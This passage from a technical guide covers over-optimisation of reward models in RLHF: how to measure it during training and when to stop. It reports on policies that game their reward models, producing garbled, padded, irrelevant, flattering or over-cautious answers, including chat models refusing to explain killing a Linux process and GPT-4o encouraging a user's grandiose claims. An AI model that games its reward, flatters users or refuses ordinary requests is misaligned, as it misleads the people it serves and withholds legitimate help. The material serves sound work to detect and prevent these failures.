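If the true β is 0.4, an engineer who assumes 0.5 stops at 7.4 nats and still keeps 91% of the possible gain, while one who assumes 0.3 stops at 106 nats and keeps only 38%. When the reward model's quality is in doubt, it is therefore safer to underestimate it.

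The synthetic set-up may also understate the problem. The gold model only imitates people's preferences, and people sometimes choose answers that merely appear to be what they want. Optimising against human comparisons can exploit that weakness, but an experiment with a gold model can't detect it.

### What later experiments confirm and change

The gold score also rises and then falls with other models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained an open 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps of PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round of training, the gold score fell below zero at KL distances beyond about 200 nats.

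They then retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons and ran further rounds. Policies restarted from the reference model improved with each round. Those that continued from the previous round's over-optimised policy did not recover, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score never rose above zero. Stopping too late can therefore do more harm than the formula suggests if the same policy will be trained further.

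In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found the scaling rule for data that Gao and colleagues couldn't. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score each proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 11% between 30,000 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish fast.

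Their theory also suggests how far to optimise. The gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons (adjusted for how well they carry over to new prompts), whichever is smaller. Once the KL distance exceeds that logarithm, optimising further can't raise this upper limit. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL distance. These KL values don't transfer directly to PPO, because the experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, neither of which trains the policy.

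Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n and some related methods, true quality can follow only four patterns: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or a steady fall. So under best-of-n, quality that has begun to fall after a peak won't recover as n grows. The proof doesn't cover PPO training, where quality might dip and recover more than once.

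*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO, and one of its runs looks like the steady fall. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL distance was still below 0.01. The sample is small, but the decline was not due to chance, since accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points by the end of training. A rule that always allows some early training on the assumption that quality rises first would have failed here.

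Newer work also qualifies the finding about policy size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were judges, language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. The policies learned from these verdicts through online direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred story relative to the other. A 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold ratings.

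When the proxy judge reasoned in writing before its verdict, larger policies peaked sooner. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest gold rating near the end of the roughly 460 steps, while the 4-billion policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy moved more slowly and peaked at the same KL distance, so it should, if anything, have needed more steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they used a different algorithm and a different kind of reward model, and their data don't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, an engineer who moves to a larger policy should not assume that the old number of steps is still safe.

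A more accurate reward model does not always permit longer training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. They also lost less afterwards, falling an average of 60 rating points between the peak and the end of the run, compared with 130 for the others. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. The advantage of the verdict-only judges is also less certain than it looks from the ratings, because a different large judge preferred their policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

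### What over-optimised text looks like

In extreme cases, the damage is obvious from the text. The most heavily optimised policy of Stiennon and colleagues summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of quite different posts used the same misspellings and the same complaint about a "policy", and often ended with a plea for help. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, which may be why the reward model kept scoring them highly.

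*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a similar failure in ordinary PPO runs, where one policy strung aerospace terms together into a nearly meaningless answer. Lambert also lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and masses of special characters as failures.

Fluent answers can also be over-optimised, and these are harder to recognise. Some are too long. Others stay on topic but miss the request. In one example from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the user asked for a price comparison between the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and the answer discussed Caribbean travel at length without giving one. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) found this loss of relevance in most of its examples. As the legal model's answers became less accurate, they grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them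 look more professional.

Excessive caution is another common sign. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) cites both it and wordiness as examples of over-optimised dialogue. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, though he attributes such refusals partly to the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed models.

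Flattery is also a sign of falling quality. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies found that some forms of it grow stronger after RLHF, but it is often unclear whether the reward model or the training algorithm is responsible. Lambert gives the example of GPT-4o, which, after an update in April 2025, encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

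Several of these faults can develop together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways of raising the score. Correcting one may leave the others in place. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, a length penalty dealt with the long answers, but the policy could still become too cautious.

Some signs of falling quality only show up across many answers. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of one policy's stories began with the same line at the point where its gold rating was highest. Any one of these stories might have seemed fine on its own, and the gold judge, which compared stories two at a time, had rated the policy highly.

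## What to measure while the run is going

Counting opening lines would have exposed the repetition in those stories. Different faults show up in different measurements, so it makes sense to track several during a run. Asking people to judge the answers is the most direct check, but it is slow and expensive. The numbers that the training program computes anyway are the easiest to track, but they are the weakest evidence of whether the answers are good.

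### Asking people, or a model in their place

Bai and colleagues compared two models by having crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations and pick the better of the models' two answers at every turn. They counted each pick as a win and calculated Elo ratings from the wins, as in chess. A lead of 174 Elo points predicts a 73% chance of winning, as does a lead of 1 in the reward model's score, so people's ratings and the reward model's predictions can be compared on one scale.

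The team rated successive checkpoints of its final models this way. The ratings rose considerably during training, but significantly less than the reward model's scores had predicted. Over-optimisation was only one possible reason for the gap. During training, the policy wrote only the last answer in a conversation written by other models, whereas in the test the two competing models wrote every answer. Elo ratings also assume that leads add up. If checkpoint C leads B by 2 points and B leads A by 2, the scale implies that people prefer C to A 98% of the time, which may be too high even if both smaller leads are accurate.

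To separate these causes, the team had the reward model score the conversations that the crowdworkers had judged. This alone removed a significant part of the gap. Counting only which answer the reward model preferred, not by how much, made little further difference. So if people's ratings are lower than the reward model predicted, an engineer should check whether the ratings and predictions were based on the same kind of prompts before concluding that the policy has exploited the reward model.

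The closer two checkpoints are in quality, the more comparisons it takes to tell them apart. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error after n comparisons is 0.5/√n. About 400 comparisons are just enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split, but a 52% win rate takes 2,500. Neighbouring checkpoints late in a run may well be that close, so it is better to compare checkpoints further apart in training.

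The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure. Suppose 24 out of 100 comparisons favour the new checkpoint, 16 favour the old one and 60 are undecided. The new checkpoint's win rate is 60% if the undecided comparisons are discarded and 54% if each counts as half a win.

Human ratings usually arrive too late for deciding when to stop a run, but they can still help in choosing among the saved checkpoints. A team that is already collecting fresh comparisons can get these ratings with little extra work. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly and had crowdworkers talk to several checkpoints at once, so they could use the same conversations to train new models and compare the checkpoints.

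Human judgement is also a noisy standard. On one sample, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor. People also judge only what the test asks about. The Elo curves covered only helpfulness, so they could not have shown that a policy was becoming less safe.

A strong language model can compare answers in place of human raters and give results much sooner. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare the policy's answers with those of the model before RLHF. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. Ties counted as half a win. When the policy was trained against an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty, its win rate fell markedly late in the run.

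Such a judge has its own biases. If both the judge and the reward model overrate long answers, the win rate will rise along with the training score and won't reveal the problem. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, also found it hard to tell two models of similar ability apart, and looked for signals that would at least reveal serious failures.

### Held-out reward models

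A held-out reward model can check the policy far more often than people can. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half at random, trained one set of reward models on each half, and used only the first set to train policies. Their models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, all seven policies trained against the largest reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. All seven held-out reward models scored all seven policies throughout training, which gave 49 curves per experiment.

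Scores from two reward models have different zero points, so they need a common baseline. Bai and colleagues computed each model's average score on the same few thousand examples and subtracted it from that model's scores. For example, if the policy's average score rises from 0.5 to 2.5 under the training reward model and from −1 to 0.4 under the held-out model, the gains are 2 and 1.4, and the training score overstates the improvement by 0.6.

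In every case, the two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the held-out score lower. In the highlighted run, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. That number probably won't apply to other runs, partly because these policies could write at most 32 tokens per answer and so had little opportunity to exploit a preference for length.

A gap between the scores means the training score overstates progress, but the held-out score may still be rising. A fall in the held-out score is a stronger reason to stop. The clearest case came from policies trained against reward models of their own size, where the 52-billion-parameter held-out model eventually gave poor scores to the policies with small reward models.

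Larger held-out reward models distinguished better between strong and weak policies, so a small one's score may stay flat while the policy's quality is changing. Test-set accuracy alone is not enough for choosing a reward model. Zheng and colleagues found that one of their reward models was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after 1,000, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

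Splitting the data makes the reward models somewhat less accurate. According to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. The held-out model adds little computing because it processes each answer only once, and its result can be available within the same training step.

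The main weakness is that the two reward models may make the same mistakes. One can write their scores as

training score = quality + shared error + error of the training model

held-out score = quality + shared error + error of the held-out model

Subtracting the held-out reward model's score from the training reward model's score cancels any error the two share. The gap therefore widens when the policy exploits a quirk that only the training model has, but not when it exploits a preference for long answers that labellers expressed in both models' data, because both scores then rise together. Splitting the data randomly makes shared errors likely, because the same people compared answers from the same language models in both halves. A held-out model trained on comparisons from other labellers, and built on another language model, should share fewer errors. Some teams compute the reward from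 several reward models, but then none of these is independent of the training.

Even without a second reward model, an engineer can compare the policy's reward scores with those of the answers in the preference data. Bai and colleagues did this separately for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. On helpfulness, the policy's average score was well within the range of the data. On harmlessness, it had reached the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. Their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A single average over both kinds of prompt would have hidden the imbalance. The team partly fixed it by training on more helpfulness prompts.

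Another check that takes little compute uses human comparisons directly. Bai and colleagues periodically took held-out pairs of answers and recorded how often the policy gave a higher average log-probability per token to the answer people preferred. This needs no generation and no second reward model. But it tests the policy only on answers that other models wrote, so a policy could do well on it while its own answers were getting worse.

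### Guard metrics

A guard metric is a test result that must not fall during the run, like the benchmarks that Kutalev and Markoff tracked. It is most useful for skills that the training prompts don't exercise. Bai and colleagues used the knowledge test MMLU, six tests of trivia, science and text completion, and the programming test HumanEval. For the finished model, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends safety tests and adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad answers. Some of these could also run during training. A set of harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the policy has begun to refuse too much.

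A moderate fall in scores on these tests is more suspicious in a large model than in a small one, where it may be a normal effect of RLHF. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, RLHF lowered small models' scores on most of them, but it raised the largest models' scores, except on TriviaQA, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

A benchmark score can also fall because of the test's format. RLHF concentrates a policy's probability on fewer answers, so a rigid format may test phrases that the policy rarely uses. After training, Bai and colleagues' models were more than ten times less likely to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, which made that test of bias too noisy to use. They also worried that their programming results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is picked. They tried five temperatures and two other sampling settings on the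 largest models, and compared each model at its best setting. Reading some of the newly failed answers before stopping a run over a benchmark can show whether the policy lost the skill or only changed its style.

#### How large a fall is real

If a policy answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such results on separate sets of questions is about 2 points, so a fall of less than 4 points could easily be due to chance.

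Using the same questions each time allows a sharper test. Let b be the number of questions that the policy used to get right and now gets wrong, and c the number that changed the other way. Out of n questions, accuracy has fallen by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly

√(b + c) / n

If 60 of the 1,000 questions went from right to wrong and 40 went from wrong to right, accuracy fell by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. That is borderline evidence of a real fall, but a comparison that ignored the pairing would have found nothing unusual. Small tests are noisy even with pairing. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a net loss of three lowers the score by almost 2 points.

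Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A score falls by more than two standard errors by chance about 2.3% of the time, so a healthy run with five benchmarks, each evaluated ten times, will have about one such fall on average. With a limit of three standard errors, only about one healthy run in fifteen would have a false alarm. Each score should be compared with that of the model before RLHF rather than the previous check, since a skill can decline by half a point at every check without any single drop standing out.

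With a limited budget, it is better to evaluate on more questions than to evaluate more often. If quality follows the formula of Gao and colleagues and peaks at step 200, then with a check every 40 steps, the nearest checkpoint is at most 20 steps from the peak and keeps more than 99% of the gain. Infrequent evaluations can be slow to catch a sudden collapse, but the run's own statistics will usually reveal one sooner.

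*EvalStop* (2026) compared such tests with other signals in a simulation of a computing platform that runs many RLHF jobs. Test results were a better guide to when a job should end than the training loss or the reward model's score, and they triggered a stop in only 1.5% of healthy runs. But the training curves came from formulas fitted to the results of Gao and colleagues, so the simulation assumed that a suitable test exists and that its results fall when quality does. Such a test is hard to find for open-ended answers, because a policy can keep its accuracy in mathematics while it becomes wordier and more flattering.

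### KL distance

The training program usually has the KL distance already, because it needs the same quantities for the KL penalty. The simplest estimate, the average difference in log-probability, is noisy because single tokens can make negative contributions. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, gives the alternative that many programs use:

ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = reference probability / policy probability

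If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the simple estimate is 0.69 and this one is 0.19. With the probabilities swapped, the estimates are −0.69 and 0.31. Both estimates have the same average over many samples from the policy, but the second is never negative and fluctuates less.

Programs also differ in whether they report the distance per token or per answer. A distance of 0.1 nats per token is 30 nats for an answer of 300 tokens. If answers become longer, the distance per answer rises even when the distance per token stays the same.

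A rising KL distance is normal, since a policy can't improve without moving away from its starting point. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. They explain this with a series expansion for small changes in the policy. The KL distance starts at zero, its minimum, so it grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in proportion to the change, because the starting model hasn't been optimised for it. If a gain of 1 point takes 4 nats, a gain of 2 points should therefore take about 16 nats, and 3 points about 36.

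Plotting the training score against the square root of the KL distance is useful. If the line flattens, the policy is moving further for less reward, as one would expect of a random walk at a plateau. But a straight line doesn't prove that the policy is improving. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy scores kept rising roughly along such a line after true quality had peaked. The relation is also less reliable for small models. Bai and colleagues saw some instability in theirs, and Zheng and colleagues found only a weak relation with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

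KL values from different methods are not comparable. Bai and colleagues estimate that picking the best of 64 answers from the starting model gives a KL distance of about 4.2 nats. Their final RLHF models were, very roughly, as good as or better than the starting model with best-of-64 selection, but KL distances in their runs could be tens of nats. Best-of-64 only chooses among answers that the starting model already gives, and it can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning also changes wording that has no bearing on quality, and every such change adds to the distance. A limit of 10 nats from one project may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

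Some harmful changes barely affect the KL distance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone at very little cost in KL. Suppose that the reference model opens 5% of its answers with praise for the user and the policy opens 90% of them that way. If nothing else changes, the KL distance is only

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95) ≈ 2.4 nats

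A user would notice the difference at once, but on a plot that reaches 50 nats it would be almost invisible.

### Length, entropy and repetition

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for signals of this kind by comparing good and bad PPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter Chinese policy. In a plain PPO run, the reward rose and the training loss settled, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. When this happened, the KL distance and the length of the answers rose sharply, and the answers' perplexity fell sharply. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about each token. A value of 2 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

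These signals work better for detecting a collapse than for deciding when to stop. Length and perplexity also changed early in the runs that stayed stable, perhaps because the reward model gave higher scores to a certain style. So some early change is expected, and a sharp change later deserves more attention.

Average answer length is easy to record. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a policy trained against an ordinary reward model wrote much longer answers than one whose reward model filtered out features irrelevant to people's preferences. Length can also rise for good reasons, such as when the starting model was too brief. An engineer can check by having people or a judge model compare old and new answers of similar length. If the new answers no longer win, the added length probably explains most of the higher score.

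Answer quality can decline while length stays stable. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, quality still declined late in the run with a length penalty, because a model can become overly cautious without writing longer answers, for example by giving very short refusals.

Entropy measures uncertainty at each token directly. With p for the probability of each possible next token, it is

H = −Σ p ln p

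If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one of them has a 99% probability, it is 0.06, and if the choice is certain, it is zero. Perplexity on the policy's own answers contains nearly the same information, since its logarithm is an estimate of the average entropy.

Entropy normally falls during RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that on a test of gender bias, their RLHF models behaved much like the starting model sampled at a temperature of about 0.6. A rapid fall towards zero is worrying because all answers to a prompt become nearly identical, leaving training with nothing to compare. Lian describes this as a known weakness of GRPO, where a group of equally good answers has advantages of zero. A sustained rise in entropy is less common and may mean that noisy updates are making the text less coherent.

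Entropy is averaged over tokens, so it can miss repetition across answers. If a policy always begins with the same sentence but varies the rest of the answer, entropy is low in that sentence, but the average hardly changes. Two other measures help. The share of short word sequences that occur more than once within an answer reveals loops and padding, and the share of answers that begin or end with the same words reveals stock phrases. The second measure would probably also have caught the constant advice to seek therapy, but neither can detect invented facts.

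### PPO's own statistics

Several of the numbers PPO reports look like measures of progress but mostly describe the updates. The policy loss is the most misleading. In plain PPO, it is minus the average, over tokens, of the advantage times the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and the normalised advantages average zero, so the loss is about zero however good or bad the policy is. This is why the loss did not show that Zheng and colleagues' run was failing. The value model's loss only measures how well it predicts rewards, and rewards can be very easy to predict when the policy's answers are uniformly bad.

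The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability ratio has left the permitted range. If it rises, the steps are probably too large and the learning rate too high. A low clip fraction is weaker evidence about the learning rate, because a run that takes a single step on each batch has a clip fraction of zero at any learning rate. Clipping also does not keep the policy inside the range, as Lian explains, because nothing pulls a ratio back once it passes the limit. Updates for other tokens can push it further.

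The standard deviation of the advantages before normalisation may be the most useful number for detecting damage at a plateau. If it has shrunk to a small fraction of its early value while the updates are as large as before, normalisation is probably magnifying noise. With GRPO, one can also record the share of prompts whose answers all get nearly the same reward. Both numbers take almost no extra compute, but they can look the same whether the policy has finished learning or is stuck, so they can only be interpreted alongside the training score and a measure of quality.

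### Detectors inside the model

Some newer signals come from the internal activity of the reward model or the policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a reward model that compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. The model is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

The detector checks whether the policy's answers lie unusually far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space. With s for the numbers that describe an answer, μ for the average over the starting model's answers and Σ for their covariance matrix (which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together), the distance is

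D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to normal variation. If one of two independent numbers has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10, a shift of 3 in the first adds as much to the distance as a shift of 30 in the second. In tests on Llama2-7B, this distance clearly separated bad answers from normal ones, while two simpler distances did not.

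If the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, so we can calculate the probability that an answer would lie that far out by chance. The detector flags answers whose probability is below a threshold such as 1%. With 128 numbers per answer, the typical distance is about 11.3, and a 1% threshold flags distances above about 13. The share of flagged answers is the signal to watch. In runs with ordinary reward models, it stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

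The researchers checked the flags against GPT-4, which looked for heavy repetition, excessive caution and answers that strayed from the request. The flags matched GPT-4's judgments across four language models and fifteen datasets. But GPT-4 was not told to look for flattery or invented facts, so these results don't show whether the detector finds them. An answer can also be unusual because it is better than anything the starting model wrote. The 1% limit is not a reliable false-alarm rate, because the method first removes extreme answers from the starting model's sample to make the rest look more normal. Anyone who uses the method should measure the false-alarm rate on fresh answers from the starting model.

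The paper also tested the detector as a stopping signal. The researchers trained a Llama2-7B policy with PPO against an ordinary reward model and stopped early based on the share of flagged answers. GPT-4 judged the stopped policy substantially better than one trained to the end, on both datasets tested. The stopped policy also beat one trained with a KL penalty, even though the researchers had chosen the strength of that penalty from eight values.

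This is direct evidence that stopping on a measured signal can preserve quality. It does not show that this signal is better than a held-out reward model or a well-chosen fixed number of steps, since the test included neither. The paper also doesn't give the threshold at which training stopped, so others can't copy the rule directly. GPT-4 both helped validate the detector and judged the final answers, which may have favoured the method. The detector also needs the compressed reward model even when the policy trains against an ordinary one, because outliers inside an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to bad answers.

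*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, largely by the same researchers, needs no special reward model. It looks at the last layer of the policy, which takes in a list of numbers for each token and puts out another. The "energy" of a list is the sum of its absolute values, and the energy loss is

energy of the layer's input − energy of its output

averaged over the answer's tokens. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −2, 1), the energies are 6 and 4 and the loss is 2. The signal is almost free, because the policy computes both lists anyway.

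Energy loss rose steadily in all the PPO runs, so a rise alone means little. It rose much more in answers that GPT-4 had marked as bad than in normal ones. This pattern was most consistent in the last layer, while earlier layers varied with the model and the data. The researchers also proved that, up to a certain level of energy loss, an upper limit on how much the answer can depend on the prompt falls as energy loss rises. Beyond that level the limit rises again, and even where the limit falls, the actual dependence may not.

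They therefore measured relevance directly, by comparing how well a language model predicts the answer with the prompt and without it. Answers with excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts. An engineer could also track this comparison during the run. It is easier to interpret than energy loss but requires one more pass over each answer.

The paper used energy loss as a penalty in the reward, not as a signal for stopping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that either use puts a signal under optimisation pressure and can make it unreliable. A penalty creates much more pressure because it influences every update and pushes the policy towards answers that avoid it, while a stopping rule only chooses among a few dozen checkpoints. A signal that is already part of the reward is therefore a poor choice for deciding when to stop.

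*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) trained classifiers to detect reward hacking from a model's internal activity while it writes. The classifiers agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. However, the models had learned to cheat from examples in supervised training, so it is still unclear how well this works during an RLHF run.

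### Which danger each signal can reveal

Answer length, score and KL distance are available at every step, so an engineer can use them to decide when to check answer quality directly. If answers suddenly become longer or the score stops rising with the KL distance, that is a good time to save a checkpoint and have people or a strong judge compare it with an earlier one.

| Signal | Danger it can reveal | Cost and delay | What it can miss |
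|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Over-optimisation, including new kinds | High; often days | Small differences; faults that people don't notice |
| Language model as judge | Over-optimisation | Moderate; minutes to hours | Tastes that the judge shares with the reward model |
| Held-out reward model | Exploitation of the training reward model's own errors | Low, after splitting the data | Errors that both reward models share |
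| Guard metrics | Loss of skills, from random drift or over-optimisation | Moderate; minutes to hours | Poor style, flattery, small losses |
| KL distance | Drift without gain; sudden instability | Almost none | Harmful changes that need little drift |
| Answer length | Exploitation of a preference for long answers | None | Excessive caution; false statements |
| Entropy and repetition | Collapse into a few stock answers | Almost none | Varied answers that are wrong |
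| Clip fraction | Steps that are too large | None | Any fault in the reward |
| Spread of advantages before normalisation | Noisy updates at a plateau | None | Whether the policy has finished learning or is stuck |
| Outliers in a compressed reward model | Repetitive, evasive or irrelevant answers | Low, after training the special reward model | Bad answers that resemble the starting model's |
| Energy loss | Answers that lose touch with the prompt | Almost none | Relevant answers that are wrong; no tested threshold for stopping |

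## Setting the rule for when to stop

An engineer who tracks these signals still has to decide how large a change should end the run. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* recommends acting once the average score has risen significantly and the model is still intact. Applying this consistently requires defining "risen significantly" as a minimum gain in the score, usually combined with a test for a plateau, and "still intact" as a margin for each guard metric, which is the largest fall allowed. Because every measurement is noisy, the rule also needs a patience setting, which is the number of bad evaluations in a row allowed before acting.

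### Putting numbers on the advice

The gain is the policy's average score minus the starting model's average on the same prompts. Kutalev and Markoff plotted both averages throughout training. The minimum gain is a matter of judgement, but the Bradley-Terry formula helps by converting score differences into preference rates. For example, if the new answer scores 0.5 points higher, the formula predicts that people would prefer it 62% of the time. A team can therefore choose the lowest preference rate that would justify a release and convert it into a minimum gain.

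Requiring a minimum gain keeps the engineer from mistaking a stalled run for a finished one, since both have a flat score. *What Broke & Why* lists a flat success rate among the symptoms of a broken run, and its first check is whether the model can solve the task. A stalled run needs a repair, such as easier prompts or a reward that gives partial credit. But a large gain does not prove that the policy is good. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal model's reward rose while its accuracy fell from the start. The checks for damage should therefore apply from the first evaluation, whatever the gain.

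For the plateau test, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, give a formula that compares the latest progress with the total:

(score now − score k steps ago) / (score now − score at the start) ≤ δ

If the score has risen from 0 to 2 and k steps ago it was 1.92, the ratio is 0.04. This is below a δ of 0.05, so the run counts as flat. Dividing by the total gain lets the same δ work for reward models with different scales. Ghosh and colleagues leave the choice of k and δ to the user. The test is useless at the start, when the total gain is close to zero and the ratio fluctuates widely, which is another reason to require a minimum gain.

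Guard metrics need margins because stopping whenever any benchmark begins to fall would end nearly every run. A reasonable margin is three standard errors below the starting model's result, since chance alone rarely produces such a large fall. In *LLMZero* (2026), by contrast, guard metrics can't end a run. An AI agent looks at plots of the run every 15 minutes and decides whether to continue. Its instructions allow it to stop only if the run has no realistic chance of beating the best validation score so far, and never before step 10. It may consider rewards, entropy and KL distance, but none of them can justify a stop. This rule suits a search for the best settings on a single task, but training a general assistant also requires guard metrics that can end the run.

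### How much noise to expect

If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 500 prompts has a standard error of

1 / √500 ≈ 0.045

and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.063. Two evaluations that differ by 0.05 points are therefore indistinguishable. Halving the noise takes four times as many prompts. *What Broke & Why* recounts an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the number of samples rose to 500. With 36 samples, the standard error would be 0.17.

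If every evaluation uses the same prompts, the remaining noise comes mostly from randomly sampling the model's responses. An engineer can measure it by evaluating one checkpoint several times and taking the standard deviation of the results.

The training score comes from a new batch at every step, so averaging it over recent steps reduces the noise. Suppose each batch has 512 answers, again with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.044 for one batch average and 0.063 for the difference between two. If the total gain is 2 points, the noise in the plateau ratio is about 0.03, so a test with δ = 0.02 would pass or fail largely by chance. Averaging over 20 steps cuts this noise to 0.007. The two averages must not share any steps, so k has to be at least 20. Averaging also delays the signal, here by about ten steps.

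### Stopping after two declines

The simplest patience rule counts declines in the test score. *EvalStop* stops a run after two declines in a row, each measured against the previous evaluation, and keeps the best checkpoint.

All the evidence for it comes from the simulation already mentioned. Each platform in the simulation received 200 training jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs and the rest other kinds of fine-tuning. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the test score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it kept improving to the end, apart from noise. The rules took the scores as input, but not the kind of run they came from.

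The paper compares EvalStop with two simpler rules. One stops every RLHF run at a fixed point. The other stops a run when its training loss has improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were over-optimised, and recall is the share of over-optimised runs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Computing time spent after the quality peak |
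|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | – | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed stop, halfway | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 14.9% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 26.9% |

The fixed stop did much better than the other rules on computing time, but it did worse on precision and false alarms because it also cut off runs that were still improving. The loss-plateau rule did badly because the simulated loss levelled off at the same time in good and bad runs.

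The 64.5% is puzzling because a rule that stops every RLHF run should stop 100% of the healthy ones. The numbers would fit if the paper counted the platform's other jobs, which the fixed rule never stops, as healthy runs. If so, the fixed rule stopped every healthy RLHF run, and EvalStop stopped about 2% of them, not 1.5%.

The rule stopped an average of 127 jobs when it waited for one decline, 93 when it waited for two, 57 for three and only 2 for four. The simulation evaluated each RLHF run only at every 15% of its length, so a run that peaked at 60% had hardly any evaluations left in which to show four declines. More frequent evaluations helped for the same reason. EvalStop saved 24% of the planned computing time with an evaluation every 5% of the run, 10% at the standard interval and less than 1% with an evaluation every 30%.

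The rule is less accurate when test scores are noisier. The simulated noise had a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.12, while the scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak. At a noise level of 0.05, precision was 91% and the false-alarm rate was 7%. At 0.12, precision fell to 81% and recall to 70%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 14%. The simulated noise was independent from one checkpoint to the next, and real noise may be harder to handle, according to the paper, which adds that nobody has yet run the rule on records of real training.

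### Why a margin is safer

The false-alarm rate was low because the healthy runs kept improving, which made two declines in a row rare. Many real runs level off instead, and then noise alone determines whether each evaluation score is higher or lower than the one before.

If quality is flat and the noise is independent, every ordering of the results is equally likely, so the probability of a false alarm is the share of orderings that contain two declines in a row. Ten results can come in 3,628,800 orders. According to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (*A049774*), 822,041 of these contain no two declines in a row. The other 77% would trigger the rule. With six evaluations, about half of flat runs would trigger it. Requiring three declines in a row lowers the false alarm rate for ten evaluations to 23%.

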